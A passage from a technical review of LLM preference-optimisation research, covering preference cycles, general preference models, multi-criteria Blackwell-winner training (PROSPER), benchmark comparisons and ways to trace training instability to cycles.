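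The mixture is also difficult to reach in practice. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that with small enough steps, the average of all policies during training approaches a von Neumann winner, but the last policy may not. In the earlier example, the average of the starting policy and the next 12 is about (0.26, 0.40, 0.33). This average loses to its strongest single opponent 53.5% of the time, while the policy after nine updates loses to x 78% of the time. Developers normally release a late checkpoint, and running a mixture of many checkpoints would be expensive.

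### Models that can represent a cycle

A scalar reward model can't represent a cycle, so methods that account for cycles need either a judge that compares answers directly or a general preference model. A general preference model gives each answer a position on one or more circles. With a single circle, an answer beats any answer less than half a turn ahead of it, by a margin proportional to the sine of the angle between them. Three answers spaced a third of a turn apart therefore form a cycle.

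A single circle can't represent an answer that beats every member of a cycle, because those members would all have to lie in the half-circle ahead of it, and answers within one half-circle can't form a cycle. Huang and colleagues prove that adding circles helps, but that no fixed number is enough for every cycle. They therefore add an ordinary scalar reward, which can put one answer above all the others.

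On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a model picks out good answers, the hybrid scored 70.95% with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 70.10% for a scalar reward and 70.08% for a general preference model with one circle. The differences are small, but most of the benchmark involves picking the correct answer, so representing real cycles adds little to a model's score.

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) combines a general preference model with GRPO-style training. For each circle, the method averages an answer's margins against the others in its group and normalises the result. It then sums these normalised averages across circles, using weights that depend on the prompt. A controller lowers the weight on any circle that starts to account for too much of the variation.

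Trained this way, Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 56.5% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, after a correction for length. GRPO with a scalar reward reached 41.9%. This is a large gain, but three other results in the paper suggest that little of it comes from representing cycles:

- With one circle, which can already represent a cycle, the method reached only 44.2%. Most of the gain came from going from one circle to three.
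- Normalising all the circles together, instead of separately, cost about 4 points, and switching off the controller cost 3.7.
- In two older training methods, replacing the 8-billion-parameter scalar reward model with a general preference model of the same size lowered the score, from 42.6% to 39.5% and from 40.4% to 39.0%.

Averaging the margins gives each answer a single number, so the advantages within one group can't form a cycle. If a group has three answers, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by the same margin, all three get an advantage of zero.

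### Several criteria at once

Judging criteria separately can make the verdicts on each one more consistent, but the minimax theorem no longer applies when the rival may also choose the criterion. Suppose answer a always wins on accuracy and answer b always wins on brevity. Neither criterion has a cycle. If the learner gives a with probability p and the rival gives it with probability q, the learner's win rates are

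accuracy: ½ + (p − q)/2

brevity: ½ − (p − q)/2.

The learner's result is the lower of its win rates on the two criteria. If the rival chooses its mixture first, the learner can copy it and get ½ on both criteria. If the learner goes first, its best choice is p = ½. The rival then always answers a, and the learner wins only ¼ of the comparisons on accuracy. The order of play now matters. Training a policy against copies of itself doesn't reveal this problem, because any policy gets ½ on both criteria against itself.

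A Blackwell winner is a policy whose lowest win rate, over all criteria and all rivals, is as high as possible. In this example it is the even mixture, with a guaranteed win rate of ¼. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Blackwell*, seek a milder version in which the rival pays a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy. Their algorithm, PROSPER, works in four steps:

1. For each prompt, sample answers from the current policy and the reference, and compare them on every item of a checklist.
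2. For each item, give more weight to the reference answers that the current policy struggles to beat. The weight is proportional to exp(−win rate/c), where c is the strength of the rival's penalty.
3. Pick the item with the lowest value of −c × ln(average of those weights), and score answers by their weighted win rate on that item alone.
4. Adjust the policy so that differences in how much it raises the answers' log-probabilities match differences in their scores.

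Suppose there are two reference answers and c is 0.2. The current policy beats them 80% and 40% of the time on clarity, and beats each 60% of the time on tests. Both criteria average 60%, but step 3 gives 0.51 for clarity and 0.60 for tests, so PROSPER trains on clarity, which has the lower score. Step 2 puts 88% of the weight on the reference answer that the policy beats only 40% of the time. The formula in step 2 already gives the best rival, so developers don't need to train a second model.

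PROSPER uses a fixed reference, so each policy gets a single value and the ranking of policies can't contain a cycle. The ranking depends on the reference, as it does with the simpler win rates. Zhang and colleagues prove that if each adjustment is accurate enough, at least one policy produced during training comes close to the highest possible value.

They also tested whether judging checklist items separately reduces cycles. For 100 prompts, Qwen3-14B compared answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, either on the whole checklist at once or one item at a time. Separate judging produced fewer cycles and fewer cases with no Condorcet winner, but it eliminated neither, and both methods often produced cycles when there were enough answers per prompt. The cycle rate for separate judging is an average over items. If each of five items independently had a 20% chance of a cycle, 67% of prompts would have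 a cycle on at least one item, so an algorithm that uses every item may still encounter cycles often.

### What explains PROSPER's results

Zhang and colleagues compared PROSPER with weighted checklist rewards. In that baseline, a judge scores each answer on every checklist item, and another model chooses the weights for adding up the scores. They also tested versions of PROSPER with parts removed. All the trained models started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

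| Method | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 42.4 | 25.3 |
| Weighted checklist rewards | 42.5 | 17.2 |
| PROSPER with one joint verdict | 44.2 | 38.2 |
| PROSPER with the reference policy as the only rival | 47.6 | 33.6 |
| PROSPER | 49.2 | 37.6 |

PROSPER's 6.7-point lead over weighted checklist rewards on Arena-Hard may not be due entirely to how it combines criteria. Its judge compares answers in pairs, while the baseline's judge scores each answer alone. Zhang and colleagues used the same optimiser for both methods but didn't test a pairwise judge with fixed item weights, so the lead could come from the pairwise comparisons, the focus on the weakest item, or both.

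The lead is also not evidence that cycles harmed the baseline. The baseline's judge scores each answer separately, so the weighted totals rank the answers without cycles, even if the scores are noisy. The other versions of PROSPER are more informative. Replacing the adversarial rival with the reference policy lowered the Arena-Hard score by only 1.6 points. Replacing the separate criteria with one joint verdict lowered it by 5.0 points but made almost no difference on AlpacaEval, so the benefit of separate criteria depends on the benchmark.

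### Tracing instability to cycles

None of these six papers traces an unstable training run of a large language model to a preference cycle. Chen and colleagues show that cycles can cause oscillation in the update formula, but their simulations leave out the neural network. In a real training run by Umer and colleagues, GRPO with a scalar reward peaked early and then declined. They attribute the decline to the policy exploiting one aspect of the reward, and a fixed scalar reward contains no cycle. An abrupt change in behaviour isn't sufficient evidence of a cycle, because a policy can also switch suddenly at a tie between consistent scores.

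A developer could look for oscillation by saving checkpoints and having one judge compare them in pairs on the same prompts. If the second checkpoint beats the first and the third beats the second, but the first beats the third, the policy may be going round a cycle. If every later checkpoint loses to the earlier ones, the run is getting worse for another reason. To test whether cyclic verdicts cause the oscillation, the developer could repeat the run several times with and without them, keeping everything else the same.
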